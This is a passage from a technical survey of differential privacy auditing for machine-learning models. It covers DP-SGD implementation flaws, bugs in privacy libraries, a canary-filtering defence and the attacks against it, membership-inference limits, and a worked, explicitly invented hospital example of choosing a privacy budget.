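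Canary design explains why attacks can perform near chance even when a leak has been certified. Panda and colleagues found almost no leakage with canaries made of random tokens, but an ε of about 1 with canaries that used new tokens. An email address made of familiar tokens shares its embeddings with other text, so its effect is harder to separate from that of the other text. If Noor and colleagues had also planted new tokens, they might have found leakage in the same models.

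Training on one canary 100 times makes it easier to detect, but the stated ε already accounts for every pass. Planting 50 copies of a canary creates 50 records, and the stated ε limits what the model leaks about any one of them, not about all 50 together. The secrets in Hu and colleagues' experiments also appeared in several records, so a model could reveal them without exceeding its stated ε.

But the secrets with 50 copies in the later audit didn't leak, so repetition alone isn't enough to cause a leak. The learning rate may be part of the reason. Noor and colleagues used 0.00001 in their matched runs, while Hu and colleagues used 0.0015 to 0.006 in several of their GPT-2 comparisons. Hu and colleagues found that the learning rate had the largest effect on memorisation. The models and secrets also differed. A model can answer a question about an author's genre with one or two common words,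 which it may sometimes guess, but it has to reproduce a phone number exactly.

Only the audits by Panda and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues certify lower bounds on ε, because both used the one-run method of Steinke and colleagues. The other figures measure how well particular attacks worked on particular models.

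## Audits that exceed the stated budget and audits that find almost nothing

If a valid audit gives an empirical epsilon above the stated budget, the algorithm that ran is less private than its trainer claims, because it differs from the one in the proof.

When an audit exceeds the stated budget, the auditor should first rule out ordinary causes, such as chance, heuristics that inflate the estimate, or a figure that covers several records.

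### A proof that leaves out the division

The standard proof for DP-SGD covers the noisy sum of clipped gradients. Trainers usually divide that sum by the batch size before updating the model. Dividing by a number fixed in advance is harmless, because further computation on a differentially private output cannot weaken the guarantee. But Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that many implementations calculate the divisor from the private dataset. Some use the expected batch size, Nq, for N records sampled at rate q, and others use the actual number of records in the batch. Adding a record can then change both the sum and the divisor, but the proof accounts only for the change in the sum.

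For example, suppose the dataset has either four or five records, and every record is in every batch. The code divides the noise by the number of records, so the spread of the noise in the update is 25% larger with four records than with five. An attacker who knows the records can subtract their gradients and measure the spread of what remains across the model's parameters. With 100 parameters, that measurement has a standard error of about 7%, which puts the two cases about three standard errors apart. If the noise is ten times the clipping threshold, the standard analysis allows a separation of only 0.1 standard errors. Adding more noise doesn't help, because the attacker is measuring the noise itself. The measurement is also more precise for models with more parameters.

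The size of the dataset leaks here. This helps only an attacker who knows exactly how many other records there are, but DP is supposed to protect against that attacker. The expected batch size reveals nothing if neighbouring datasets differ by swapping one record for another, since both then have the same size N.

Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods. DPSUR is a version of DP-SGD that releases only selected updates, DPSGD-HF trains classifiers on handcrafted image features, and DP-FETA and PrivImage train image generators. DPSUR has its own code, which divides by the actual batch size. The other three use Opacus, Meta's open-source library for private training. Their released code relies on other Opacus versions, but Wang and colleagues ran them with one that divides by the expected batch size, as the methods' papers describe.

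The datasets contained four or five pictures, the noise was ten times the clipping threshold, and each result came from 10,000 trials. At this noise level, the standard analysis gives an ε of at most about 0.34 for one step at a δ of 10⁻⁵. All four implementations leaked more than their stated guarantee allows. The excess was large for the three that divide by the expected batch size and smaller for DPSUR, whose divisor changes only when the extra record is in the batch.

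Wang and colleagues plot these results as curves instead of giving single values of ε. They also cite an earlier audit of Opacus. On a small dataset, the library's accountant gave an ε of about 1.2, but the auditors measured about 2.5. They found the accounting tight for large datasets.

Recent versions of Opacus round the divisor, which is the expected batch size, down to a whole number, so adding a record usually doesn't change it. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, it changes for only one dataset size in 200, and the standard guarantee holds for the others. But DP has to hold for every dataset. Adding a record to a dataset of 140,199 raises the divisor from 700 to 701. For that pair of datasets, Wang and colleagues calculate that the guarantee they can prove for 200 training steps is weaker than the one the accountant computes.

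This calculation does not demonstrate a violation, because they assume, to make the analysis manageable, that the attacker also learns which records were in each batch. The true guarantee may therefore be better than the one they derive. The two guarantees are certain to be equal only when every batch contains every record. Their audits are direct evidence, but they cover one step on a handful of records, because the computation grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For a trainer with 60,000 records, the stated budget may still be correct, but the usual proof doesn't establish it.

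Earlier audits by Nasr and colleagues and by Steinke and colleagues did not catch the problem because they measured the noisy sum before any division. The trainer can avoid the problem by fixing the divisor in advance or by choosing the Opacus setting that leaves the sum undivided.

### Bugs in privacy libraries

An ordinary audit can show that a guarantee fails, but not which line of code is responsible. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) built a testing tool that runs a program on one dataset and records every call to a function that adds noise, along with its output. The tool then runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, replacing each noise function's output with the recorded one.

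The rest of the program should depend on the private data only through those outputs, so any difference in its behavior between the two runs is now a leak. The inputs to the noise functions may differ, but by no more than the declared sensitivity, the most that one record is supposed to change them. In one example, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds noise suited to a change of 1. Adding a record changes the doubled count by 2, so the tool identifies the faulty call. The tool also tests noise functions that the developer doesn't trust by drawing many samples from each and estimating the privacy loss.

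Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations. The table gives examples of each kind.

| Kind of error | Library | What the code did |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity too low | SmartNoise SDK | Limited extreme values, then calculated the covariance from the original data |
| Sensitivity too low | Diffprivlib, linear regression | Ignored a feature's upper bound when working out one record's largest effect |
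| Too little noise | Synthcity | Added no noise when one setting equalled the number of columns |
| Budget miscounted | MOSTLY AI | Ran two noisy calculations at ε each but counted only one |
| Private data used as if public | Diffprivlib, logistic regression | Read the list of possible labels from the data, so one person with a rare label could change it |
| Private data used as if public | Opacus | Calculated the expected batch size from the size of the dataset |

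Missing and infinite values also caused bugs. A missing value can pass the check that limits extreme values, because comparing it with any bound returns "false". Of the libraries tested for this, only Google's handled such values correctly throughout. Some bugs are harmless to privacy, such as the wrong formula that made SmartNoise SQL's accountant report more privacy loss than necessary.

Most of these findings came from comparing two runs, so they show a developer where to look but don't provide an empirical epsilon or show how much an attacker could learn in practice. The team found no violations in several other libraries, including TensorFlow Privacy and JAX Privacy, but they caution that a clean result applies only to the datasets and code paths they tested. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more.

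### Filtering out the records that audits detect

Modi and colleagues treated the empirical epsilon as a quantity for the trainer to minimise and designed a version of DP-SGD on which standard audits detect almost no leakage.

The method adds a filter to ordinary private training. Whenever a record enters a batch, the trainer gives it a score, usually the largest entry in its gradient. After each pass through the data, the highest-scoring records are permanently removed. The image experiments removed five records per class after each of 100 passes, or 5,000 in total, which is 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. A planted picture usually has an unusual gradient, so the filter tends to remove it before the model memorises it.

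Dropping records according to private data could easily break the guarantee. The proof works because each score depends only on the record itself and on the current model, which training has already made private. Suppose one dataset has records with scores 9, 5 and 3, and its neighbour has the same records plus one with score 7. If the trainer drops the top two from each, the first dataset keeps the record with score 3 and the second keeps those with scores 5 and 3. The two datasets still differ by exactly one record, now the one with score 5, so the usual proof applies to the next step.

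This would fail if the scores depended on an average over the dataset, because one added record could then change everyone's score, and the datasets could end up differing by more than that record. The trainer also has to keep the list of dropped records secret, since the proof covers only the models. The published algorithm divides by the expected batch size, so the objection by Wang and colleagues applies to it, with or without the filter, unless the trainer fixes that size in advance.

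### What the filter did to the audits

In the main tests, the auditor planted a single picture and saw only the final model. For each result, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with the picture and 200 without it. The stated budget in this table is ε = 10.

| Planted picture | Data | Empirical ε without filter | Empirical ε with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| Built along the direction of least variance | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
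| Built along the direction of least variance | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Altered to resemble another class | MNIST | 3.03 | 0 |
| Altered to resemble another class | CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Mislabelled | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Mislabelled | CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0 |

Test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each of these cases. In a wider set of 25 comparisons, the only large drop was on shopping records at a budget of 10, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

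The zeros are imprecise. With 200 models on each side and one fixed threshold, an attack with a true separation of 0.35, equivalent to an ε of about 1.3, would return zero about half the time. The figures also vary between experiments. For a blank picture on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 0, 0.36 and 0.43 with the filter in what look like identical settings, and 0.46 without it. That comparison is therefore weak evidence about the filter's effect, but the drop from 3.71 on MNIST is too large to dismiss. In a repeat of the MNIST test with 1,000 models, the figure fell from 4.01 to 0.09.

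All these values rely on the Gaussian assumption and on testing many thresholds. When Modi and colleagues used Clopper–Pearson intervals and chose the threshold on separate models, the blank picture on MNIST gave values between 0.07 and 0.67, even without the filter. An auditor who used only the strictest method could have concluded that the unfiltered model also leaked very little.

The filter also has limited capacity. With 500 mislabelled pictures planted in CIFAR-10, it removed about three-quarters of them, and the empirical epsilon for the whole group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67.

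### Attacks designed around the filter

A fair test needs an attacker who knows about the defence. Modi and colleagues tried to design a picture that the filter would miss. They repeatedly trained a model with the filter running and then adjusted the picture to make the starting model more likely to assign its wrong label and to keep the picture's gradient below the cut-off. At best, this delayed the picture's removal from about the sixth pass to the seventeenth.

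The adjusted picture was also a worse canary. It gave an empirical epsilon of 1.96 without the filter and 0 with it, compared with 2.45 and 0.65 for the original. This suggests that the attacker faces a real difficulty, because a record that doesn't stand out to the filter may also leave little trace in the model. But the search adjusted one picture in 50 steps and used the starting model as a stand-in for the trained one, so a more determined attacker might succeed.

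They also left out the most effective known attack of this type, in which Annamalai and De Cristofaro chose the model's starting weights to keep ordinary gradients small. Such weights could make the planted record easier for both the filter and the attacker to detect, and an experiment is needed to determine which effect is larger.

Attackers who could insert gradients directly defeated the filter. In one attack, they inserted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to escape removal. The empirical epsilon was 27.26 with or without the filter, which is about the highest value an audit with 200 models on each side can produce. This figure is for all 500 copies together, so it doesn't contradict a budget of 10 for one record.

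Another attack used the trainer's filter to increase leakage. The attacker inserted 500 gradients of size 1 and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction, so that the two groups cancelled out. The filter then removed the larger gradients, which left nothing to cancel the smaller ones, and the group's empirical epsilon was 27.26, compared with 4.43 without the filter. The attacker had to know the filter's settings. The attack failed with planted inputs because the attacker couldn't control the size of their gradients, so it mainly threatens federated learning, where participants submit their own gradients.

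### Lower leakage or a blind spot

Modi and colleagues offer two explanations for the near-zero results. The filtered algorithm may leak less than the theory predicts, or current audits may miss leakage that better ones will detect.

There is a good argument that the planted records really do leak less. If the filter removes a record after six of 100 passes, the model never trains on it again. Even for an attacker who watches every step, the separation due to that record's own gradients would be only about a quarter of what it would be over all 100 passes, because separation grows with the square root of the number of equal steps. The filter also resisted an attack that had defeated HAMP, a defence that hides how confident a model is but leaves the memorised record in place. An attacker who looked only at HAMP's predicted labels still detected 28.5% of mislabelled canaries at an FPR of 0.1%.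 The filter stops the model from learning the record, and in training without DP the same attack detected only 0.95% of canaries.

The argument doesn't extend to records that the filter keeps. A low true ε would require every possible record to leave little trace, including one whose gradients stay just below the cut-off throughout training. When the filter removes one record, it also keeps another that it would otherwise have removed, as in the example with scores, so an attacker might look for the effect of that record instead. The researchers checked for this on MNIST by testing whether the loss on any other training picture revealed the canary's presence, and found much weaker signals than the canary itself gives without the filter. The models differed only in whether their training data included the canary, so the test did not measure how easily an attacker could infer the other pictures'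 membership. Earlier work found that removing the most exposed records can make some of the remaining ones more exposed.

### When the measurement becomes a target

The filter finds canaries because they are unusual, which is also why auditors use them. An audit of a model trained on the filtered data therefore mostly measures how well the filter recognises canaries. It gives less information about the leakage of real records that remain in training than an audit without the filter, even though both calculate the result with the same formula.

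Choosing which score to use can fit a defence closely to the audit that tests it. On CIFAR-10, scoring records by the largest entry in the gradient brought the empirical epsilon to zero, while scoring them by the gradient's overall length left it between 1.2 and 1.4. A trainer who tries ten scores and keeps the one with the lowest audit result has partly selected for luck, as has an auditor who keeps the best of many thresholds. Testing the chosen filter on new models and on canaries not used to choose it would reduce this problem.

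Modi and colleagues hope that auditors will develop stronger attacks, that trainers will respond, and that theorists will try to prove whatever protection survives. Their method is safer to experiment with than most defences of this kind because it doesn't change the stated budget. If someone breaks the filter, the trainer still has the guarantee that ordinary DP-SGD would have given, but that guarantee remains an ε of 10 however little leakage an audit finds.

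Aiming for a low audit figure can also harm people with unusual records. In a test with coloured digits, the filter removed every picture in the rarer colour when that colour made up 0.5% of a class. When the share was 5%, it removed 21% to 28% of them and less than 1% of the other pictures. In a hospital, the filter might remove the records of the same unusual patients whom Knolle and colleagues found most exposed. Those patients would gain privacy, but the model would learn less about diagnosing people like them.

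### Attackers with too little reference data

An audit can also return a low figure, even when nobody has tried to lower it, if the attacker knows too little about the population the training data came from. Attackers usually learn about that population from reference records drawn from it. *The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) calculates how many reference records an attacker needs in a simple case.

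An algorithm takes n people's records, each with d measurements, and publishes the average plus Gaussian noise. The population itself follows a multivariate normal distribution. The noise has the same shape as the natural variation in the population but is ρ times as large, so ρ = 0.1 means noise a tenth as large as the differences between people. An attacker who knows the population exactly can calculate

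(x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − m),

where x is the target's record, r is the published average and m is the population mean. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they vary together. The formula checks whether the published average leans towards the target's record, giving less weight to directions in which people naturally differ a lot. This attack works once d is at least about n + n²ρ².

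An attacker who has to learn Σ from reference records also needs at least about n + n²ρ² of them. With 10,000 people and ρ = 0.1, that is roughly a million reference records, or 100 times as many as in the training set, ignoring constant factors. If the attacker already knew Σ and lacked only the mean, about 100 reference records would be enough.

Membership is hard to detect when the population varies enormously in some directions. The target's record and the published average can both lie far from the population mean in such a direction by chance, which can hide the small correlation that membership causes. An attacker with fewer reference records than there are such directions can't find them all, and can't correct for the ones it misses.

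Existing attacks use far less data than this. According to Haghifam and colleagues, attackers normally use reference records only to set the score threshold, while the formula for the score doesn't depend on the population. About n records are enough to set the threshold, and more don't help. Attackers often train their shadow models on overlapping samples from a pool of only 2n records. The plateau that Du and colleagues found for LiRA at about 256 shadow models may therefore reflect the limits of the attack and its data rather than the limit of how much the model leaks. Michel and colleagues' attack on successive releases is closer to the better formula because it weights directions in a similar way.

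The theorem covers averages, and nobody has yet shown the same gap for neural networks. It also rules out only a single attack that works for every population and every matching shape of noise. An attacker who learned the shape of the noise from another source, such as an earlier publication about the same population, would need far fewer records. Haghifam and colleagues therefore conclude only that current audits may underestimate the risk.

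In the language-model benchmark by Marek and colleagues, testing with only the weaker attack, which used no similar private text, would have shown almost no leakage from models on which the stronger attack scored well above chance. Relying on such a test is dangerous because an organisation cannot recall a model after publishing it, and attackers may later obtain the reference data that its auditors lacked.

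## Choosing a privacy budget from measured attacks

Practitioners have to choose ε before training starts, and the definition of DP doesn't help them choose. A common heuristic in deep learning is to keep ε below 10. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, point out that such a budget can guarantee almost nothing when translated into concrete risks. The alternative is to decide how much attack success is tolerable, then find the corresponding ε by calculation or by attacking trial models.

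### What ε alone permits

When δ is zero and a record is equally likely to be in or out, an attacker can guess which with a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of being right. One-run audits are based on this limit. It applies to the most revealing algorithm that satisfies the definition, and Gaussian noise reveals much less. The table compares the limits from ε alone with the best possible attack on a Gaussian mechanism at a δ of 10⁻⁵.

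| Stated ε | Accuracy, from ε alone | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | TPR at 0.1% FPR, from ε alone | TPR at 0.1% FPR, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 64% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 80% | 99.97% | 7.7% |

An attacker rarely starts from even odds. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, work out how far the output can move a belief. If the attacker first gives a person a probability p of being in the data, and δ is zero, the probability afterwards is at most

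p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)).

If an attacker starts with a one in 10,000 probability that a record was in the training data, an attack can raise it to at most 0.2% at ε = 3 and 23% at ε = 8. The largest possible increase at ε = 3, in percentage points, is from 18% to 82%.

Kazan and colleagues show that δ is not the chance that these limits fail. In their example, a manager starts with a 50% belief that a certain employee answered "no" in a staff survey, then sees a noisy summary of the survey released with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁷. Kazan and colleagues can guarantee that the manager's belief stays between 48% and 52% with a probability of at least 99%, which is a far weaker guarantee than 1 − 10⁻⁷.

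### Why large budgets often stop real attacks

Attacks usually, but not always, do much worse than any of these limits. *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data* (June 2026), from the European health-data project SYNTHIA, reports that even an ε of 100 often protects well against practical attacks. But *Stolen Memories* (2019) attacked private models using their internal parameters and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted".

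Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?*, explain the gap by what the attacker knows. Their practical attacker knows only a pool of 2n records, from which the trainer drew n at random, rather than every record but one. Their definition, practical membership privacy, keeps the DP inequality but averages both probabilities over the possible draws. It has its own ε, which the same formula converts into a limit on accuracy.

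In one simulation, an algorithm with an ordinary ε of 10 had a practical ε of only about 0.12, so this attacker could be right at most 53% of the time. The pool contained two extreme outliers, which act as extra noise unless the attacker knows whether they are in the data and can allow for their effect. Homogeneous data also lowered the practical ε, because no record stood out.

These simulations are very different from neural networks, and Lowy and colleagues did not analyse DP-SGD. One simulation used datasets of six records, because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of records. Others added Gaussian noise to the average of 100 records, but with a δ of 0.01, which is as large as the δ of an algorithm that publishes one of the records.

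Their limit covers joint decoding, since it applies to anything the attacker can compute from the output, but it doesn't cover an attacker who learns some of the memberships elsewhere, for instance from a later release. They also construct an algorithm that has no finite ε, although its practical ε can be below 0.08 with six records. They therefore don't recommend the practical ε as a substitute for DP. The practical ε explains why attacks fail at ε = 8, but a hospital that relied on it would be assuming that attackers will never learn any of the memberships elsewhere.

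### Deriving the risk from the noise

Guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization and the European Medicines Agency speak of re-identification or inference risk, not of ε. Bernau, Eibl and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning*, therefore let the trainer start from a maximum belief ρ that a particular person was in the data. Starting from even odds, the budget is

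ε = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

A maximum belief of 75% gives an ε of 1.1, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6. When δ isn't zero, the belief can occasionally exceed the maximum.

Few outputs raise the belief that far, so Bernau and colleagues also calculate the expected advantage, which is twice the accuracy minus one. At ε = 2.2 and δ = 0.001, they get 0.23, or an accuracy of about 61%. This calculation assumes an older noise formula that adds more noise than necessary. The exact formula adds less noise for the same ε, and the best attacker is right about 65% of the time.

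They tested these predictions on small training sets of 100 to 1,000 records, with an attacker who knows every record except the target and sees every noisy gradient. This attacker clearly beat an ordinary loss-based attack, but on shopping records, with neighbours defined by swapping a record, its advantage was only 0.10. Two swapped gradients can differ by up to twice the clipping threshold, but the real ones differed by less. When they scaled the noise to the actual difference, the advantage rose to 0.25, close to the prediction. They recommend this scaling because it avoids unnecessary noise. However, the guarantee then covers only the dataset at hand and its neighbours, and the amount of noise itself depends on private data.

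A trainer can also go straight from the settings of DP-SGD to the attacker's accuracy. At each step, the target record is in the batch with probability q, so the noisy sum follows a mixture of two bell curves. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, replace the mixture with a single curve, shifted by q times the full amount. After T steps with noise multiplier σ, an attacker who sees every update and has to tell which of two records was used has an accuracy of at most about

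Φ(q√T / σ).

The result is reported as Bayes security, which is one minus the attacker's largest possible advantage. A Bayes security of 0.98 means that the attacker is right at most 51% of the time. Over 5,000 steps, this requires a sampling rate q of about 0.00035σ, where σ is the noise multiplier. With 100,000 records and σ = 2, the average batch would contain only about 70 records. Allowing the attacker to be right 60% of the time would permit batches of about 700.

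This formula is orders of magnitude faster than a standard numerical accountant, so a trainer can try out settings interactively. Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it when σ is below 1, because the approximation is poor there. It is also loose at low FPRs. In one of their examples, it limits the TPR to 3.8% at an FPR of 1%, while the full privacy curve limits it to 1.2%.

Membership is sometimes not the secret. Everyone knows that most residents are in a census, but their answers are private. Kulynych and colleagues give one bound for three attacks: singling out a person, inferring an attribute, and reconstructing a record. If an attacker would succeed with probability b without seeing the output, then with Gaussian noise the probability after seeing it is at most

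Φ(Φ⁻¹(b) + μ).

At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, μ is about 1.67. A guess about an attribute that would be right one time in 10,000 without the model can then be right at most 2% of the time. The limit is 80% for a guess that starts with a 20% chance of being right, and 95% for one that starts at 50%. The 95% limit is higher than the 80% limit for guessing membership at even odds because the two possible values of an attribute can push the model in opposite directions, which puts their effects twice as far apart as those of presence and absence.

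For the state-level data from the 2020 US Census, with an ε of 10.6, a standard conversion limits an attacker's gain over guessing to a maximum of more than 99 percentage points. A more refined earlier method lowers that maximum to 73 points, and the new bound lowers it to 52. Kulynych and colleagues report a gain of less than 0.001 points for an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

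That last number is less reassuring than it looks, because guessing "no" for everybody is already right 99.99% of the time, which leaves an attacker at most 0.01 percentage points to gain. If the attacker instead had to pick the right one of 10,000 equally likely values, a Gaussian mechanism with the same 52-point maximum would allow a success rate of about 1%, a hundred times better than chance. Kulynych and colleagues warn that organisations could game the baseline to make a release look safe.

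Better conversions can improve a model without weakening its privacy. When Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews, they capped an attacker's gain at 15 percentage points. Their bound required about 20% less noise than the earlier method for the same cap, and the classifier's accuracy rose from 52% to 70%.

The choice of risk measure matters as much as the conversion. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) sets the noise directly from a tolerated attack advantage, which reduced the noise by a factor of up to 3.5 compared with the usual method. The paper also warns that calibrating to advantage allows a higher true positive rate at low false positive rates. A rule that only capped attack accuracy at 65% could in principle permit a true positive rate of 30% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

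A trainer can avoid this by setting the tolerance at a low FPR from the start. For Gaussian noise, the required separation is

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

A trainer who wants to keep the TPR at or below 1% when the FPR is 0.1% can set μ to at most 0.76, which corresponds to an ε of about 3.2 at a δ of 10⁻⁵. The trainer can calculate this limit without running any attacks.

### A budget on information

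Another approach replaces ε with a limit on mutual information, which we used earlier to treat an audit as a noisy channel. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) applies this limit to a model that answers queries while its parameters stay secret (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

The trainer prepares 128 overlapping subsets of the records, with every record in exactly half of them, and trains a model on each. One subset, chosen at random, is the secret, and its model answers the queries. Before releasing an answer, the trainer compares it with the other 127 models' answers. If they all agree, the answer reveals almost nothing about which subset is the secret and needs almost no noise. If they disagree, the trainer adds more noise. Because an attacker learns a little from every answer, the trainer also tracks what an ideal attacker would believe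 after the answers so far, and uses this to set the noise for the next one. With this adjustment, the total information leaked is the sum of what each answer leaks, even when the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers.

If the total information is at most B, an attacker who starts from even odds can be right with probability s only if

s · ln(2s) + (1 − s) · ln(2(1 − s)) ≤ B.

A budget of 2⁻² limits the success rate of membership inference to 83.78%, and a budget of 2⁻¹⁰ limits it to 52.21%. DP with an ε of 1 and a δ of 10⁻⁵ limits it to 73.11%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2⁻³² per query, Zhu and colleagues could answer a million queries while limiting the success rate to 51.08%. The answers were 87.79% accurate, compared with 95.80% without noise.

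Zhu and colleagues also attacked the system, making the best possible guess from the answers they received. With a budget of 2⁻²⁰ per query, the proven bound on the attack's success rate after a million queries was 100%, which guarantees nothing, but the attack was right only 52.49% of the time. They used the candidate images themselves as queries and think that better-chosen queries might reveal more. The gap between proven bounds and measured attacks therefore also appears with privacy budgets not expressed in ε.

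The paper translates its PAC limit of 51.08% on attack success into a DP ε of about 0.04, but the two guarantees match only in average success. A mutual information budget of 2⁻¹⁰ would allow a release that reveals one person's membership with certainty in 0.14% of runs and nothing in the rest. Under DP, that release would need a δ of about 0.0014, which most trainers would reject. The PAC guarantee also assumes that the data subset is chosen at random, whereas DP holds for any dataset.

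The method protects a model's answers but not its parameters, so it doesn't directly help someone who wants to publish a model. To produce a model that could be published, Zhu and colleagues used 210,000 private answers to label public images, then trained a new model on the labels they were confident about. That model was 91.86% accurate, and anyone can query it without limit. The bound on membership inference is 50.49%.

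### A worked selection

The remaining option is to train models at several budgets, attack each one, and keep the largest ε whose measured risk is tolerable. Suppose a hospital wants to publish a diagnostic model trained on scans from 20,000 patients. The attack results and diagnostic scores below are invented, but a real hospital would need the same calculations.

The hospital first fixes a threat model in which the attacker has the finished model, the scans of the patients in question and similar scans from elsewhere, but did not observe training. It chooses the patient as the unit of protection, so the trainer uses patient-level DP, and each ε below covers everything one patient contributed. The hospital will tolerate a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.1%. An attacker may then pick out ten of every 1,000 patients in the training data while wrongly flagging one of every 1,000 who are not in it.

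Next, the hospital fixes the batch size, learning rate and number of steps, since leakage at the same ε can vary with them. It then trains 20 models at each of four privacy budgets, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each patient in each model's training data. It runs two attacks on the models, a likelihood-ratio attack that scores each patient separately and a cascade that infers memberships together. The hospital sets the thresholds for both attacks using shadow models and checks that the real FPR is close to 0.1%.

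The guesses about one model share its noise, so each model counts as a single observation. Suppose that, at ε = 4, the joint attack has an average TPR of 0.20% and a standard deviation of 0.08 percentage points between models. The upper 95% confidence limit is then

0.20 + 1.73 × 0.08 / √20 = 0.23%.

The hospital uses the upper limit because underestimating the attack is the dangerous mistake here, whereas an audit needs the lower limit. The upper limit covers only the measured attacks, so the hospital adds a margin for better ones. It multiplies the limit by four because RMIA raised the TPR up to fourfold with few reference models.

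| Stated ε | Diagnostic AUC | TPR, single-record attack | TPR, joint attack | Upper limit, joint attack | With margin | Proven limit, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.14% | 0.15% | 0.17% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.18% | 0.20% | 0.23% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.35% | 0.42% | 0.48% | 1.9% | 7.7% |

The hospital tests the budgets from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that fails. This procedure keeps the chance of wrongly passing any budget at 5%, which wouldn't be true if the hospital tested them all and kept the most convenient one. The budget ε = 4 passes and ε = 8 fails, so the hospital chooses ε = 4.

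The last column shows that the experiment contributed little. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the proven limit is already below 1%, so no attack was necessary. Using the formula alone, the hospital could have chosen an ε of up to 3.2. Training 80 models let it raise ε to 4, but with a proven limit of 1.5% instead of 1%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the diagnoses improve between those two budgets.

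Finally, the hospital audits the model it intends to publish, because that model will train on more patients than the trial models did. It sets aside 2,000 patients, includes each in training with probability one half, and runs both attacks and a one-run audit. With about 1,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.1% means one false alarm, too few to confirm the 1% tolerance. But the audit can still expose a serious mistake, and the hospital shouldn't publish if the lower bound on ε exceeds 4.

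### The dispute over measured budgets

An attack gives only a lower bound on leakage, and an upper confidence limit on its success doesn't change that. The fourfold margin is a guess based on one past improvement, and a different improvement would have exceeded it. With Gaussian noise and a δ of 10⁻⁵, the gain that Annamalai and De Cristofaro achieved on CIFAR-10 by choosing the starting weights corresponds to roughly a thirteenfold increase in the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

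An average can also hide patients who are more exposed than others. A TPR of 0.2% among 10,000 members means the attacker identifies 20 patients. They could be different patients in each model or mostly the same ones, as Knolle and colleagues found in the medical datasets they audited. With 20 models per budget, the hospital would observe each patient as a member only about ten times, which is too few to estimate that patient's risk reliably. If it can't train more models, it can at least report the results for each patient group and apply the tolerance to the worst-affected group.

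Choosing ε from private data can itself leak. Suppose the risk with margin at ε = 4 is 0.99% if a certain patient is in the archive and 1.01% if not. The hospital publishes a model with ε = 4 in the first case and ε = 2 in the second, and an attacker who knows all the other records can learn something from the choice alone. The guarantee for the final training run doesn't cover this leak. Cherubin and colleagues describe a similar problem with their bound for attribute inference, which depends on the largest change in any record's gradient. If one unusual record determines that value, publishing the bound can reveal that the record was in the data. The hospital could avoid the leak by running its trials on comparable public scans, but then it would be measuring the risk to different patients.

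A company that wants to release a more accurate model has a reason to choose weak attacks when testing it, or to adopt a defence that mainly defeats audits. DP removes that incentive, because its limit on leakage holds against any attack.

Defenders of measured budgets can answer that a trainer who uses ε = 8 already relies on evidence of this kind. That ε alone allows attacks to be up to 99.97% accurate, which would not reassure any patient. Anyone who still considers the model safe must believe that real attackers will do much worse, and it is better to test that belief than to leave it unstated. The model can also fail the test, as it did at ε = 8 in the example, which gives the trainer a reason to choose a smaller budget.

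The reply is sound, but the work on conversions weakens it. Much of the apparent need for attack evidence at ε = 8 comes from converting ε into loose limits on attacks. The full privacy curve of Gaussian noise gives proven limits of 80% accuracy and a TPR of 7.7% at an FPR of 0.1%, which also hold against future attacks. A trainer can therefore first choose a proven limit that would be acceptable even if every measurement were wrong, then use attacks only to choose among the budgets that satisfy it. The hospital, for example, would decide whether it could accept a TPR of 1.5% before looking at the measured 0.2%.
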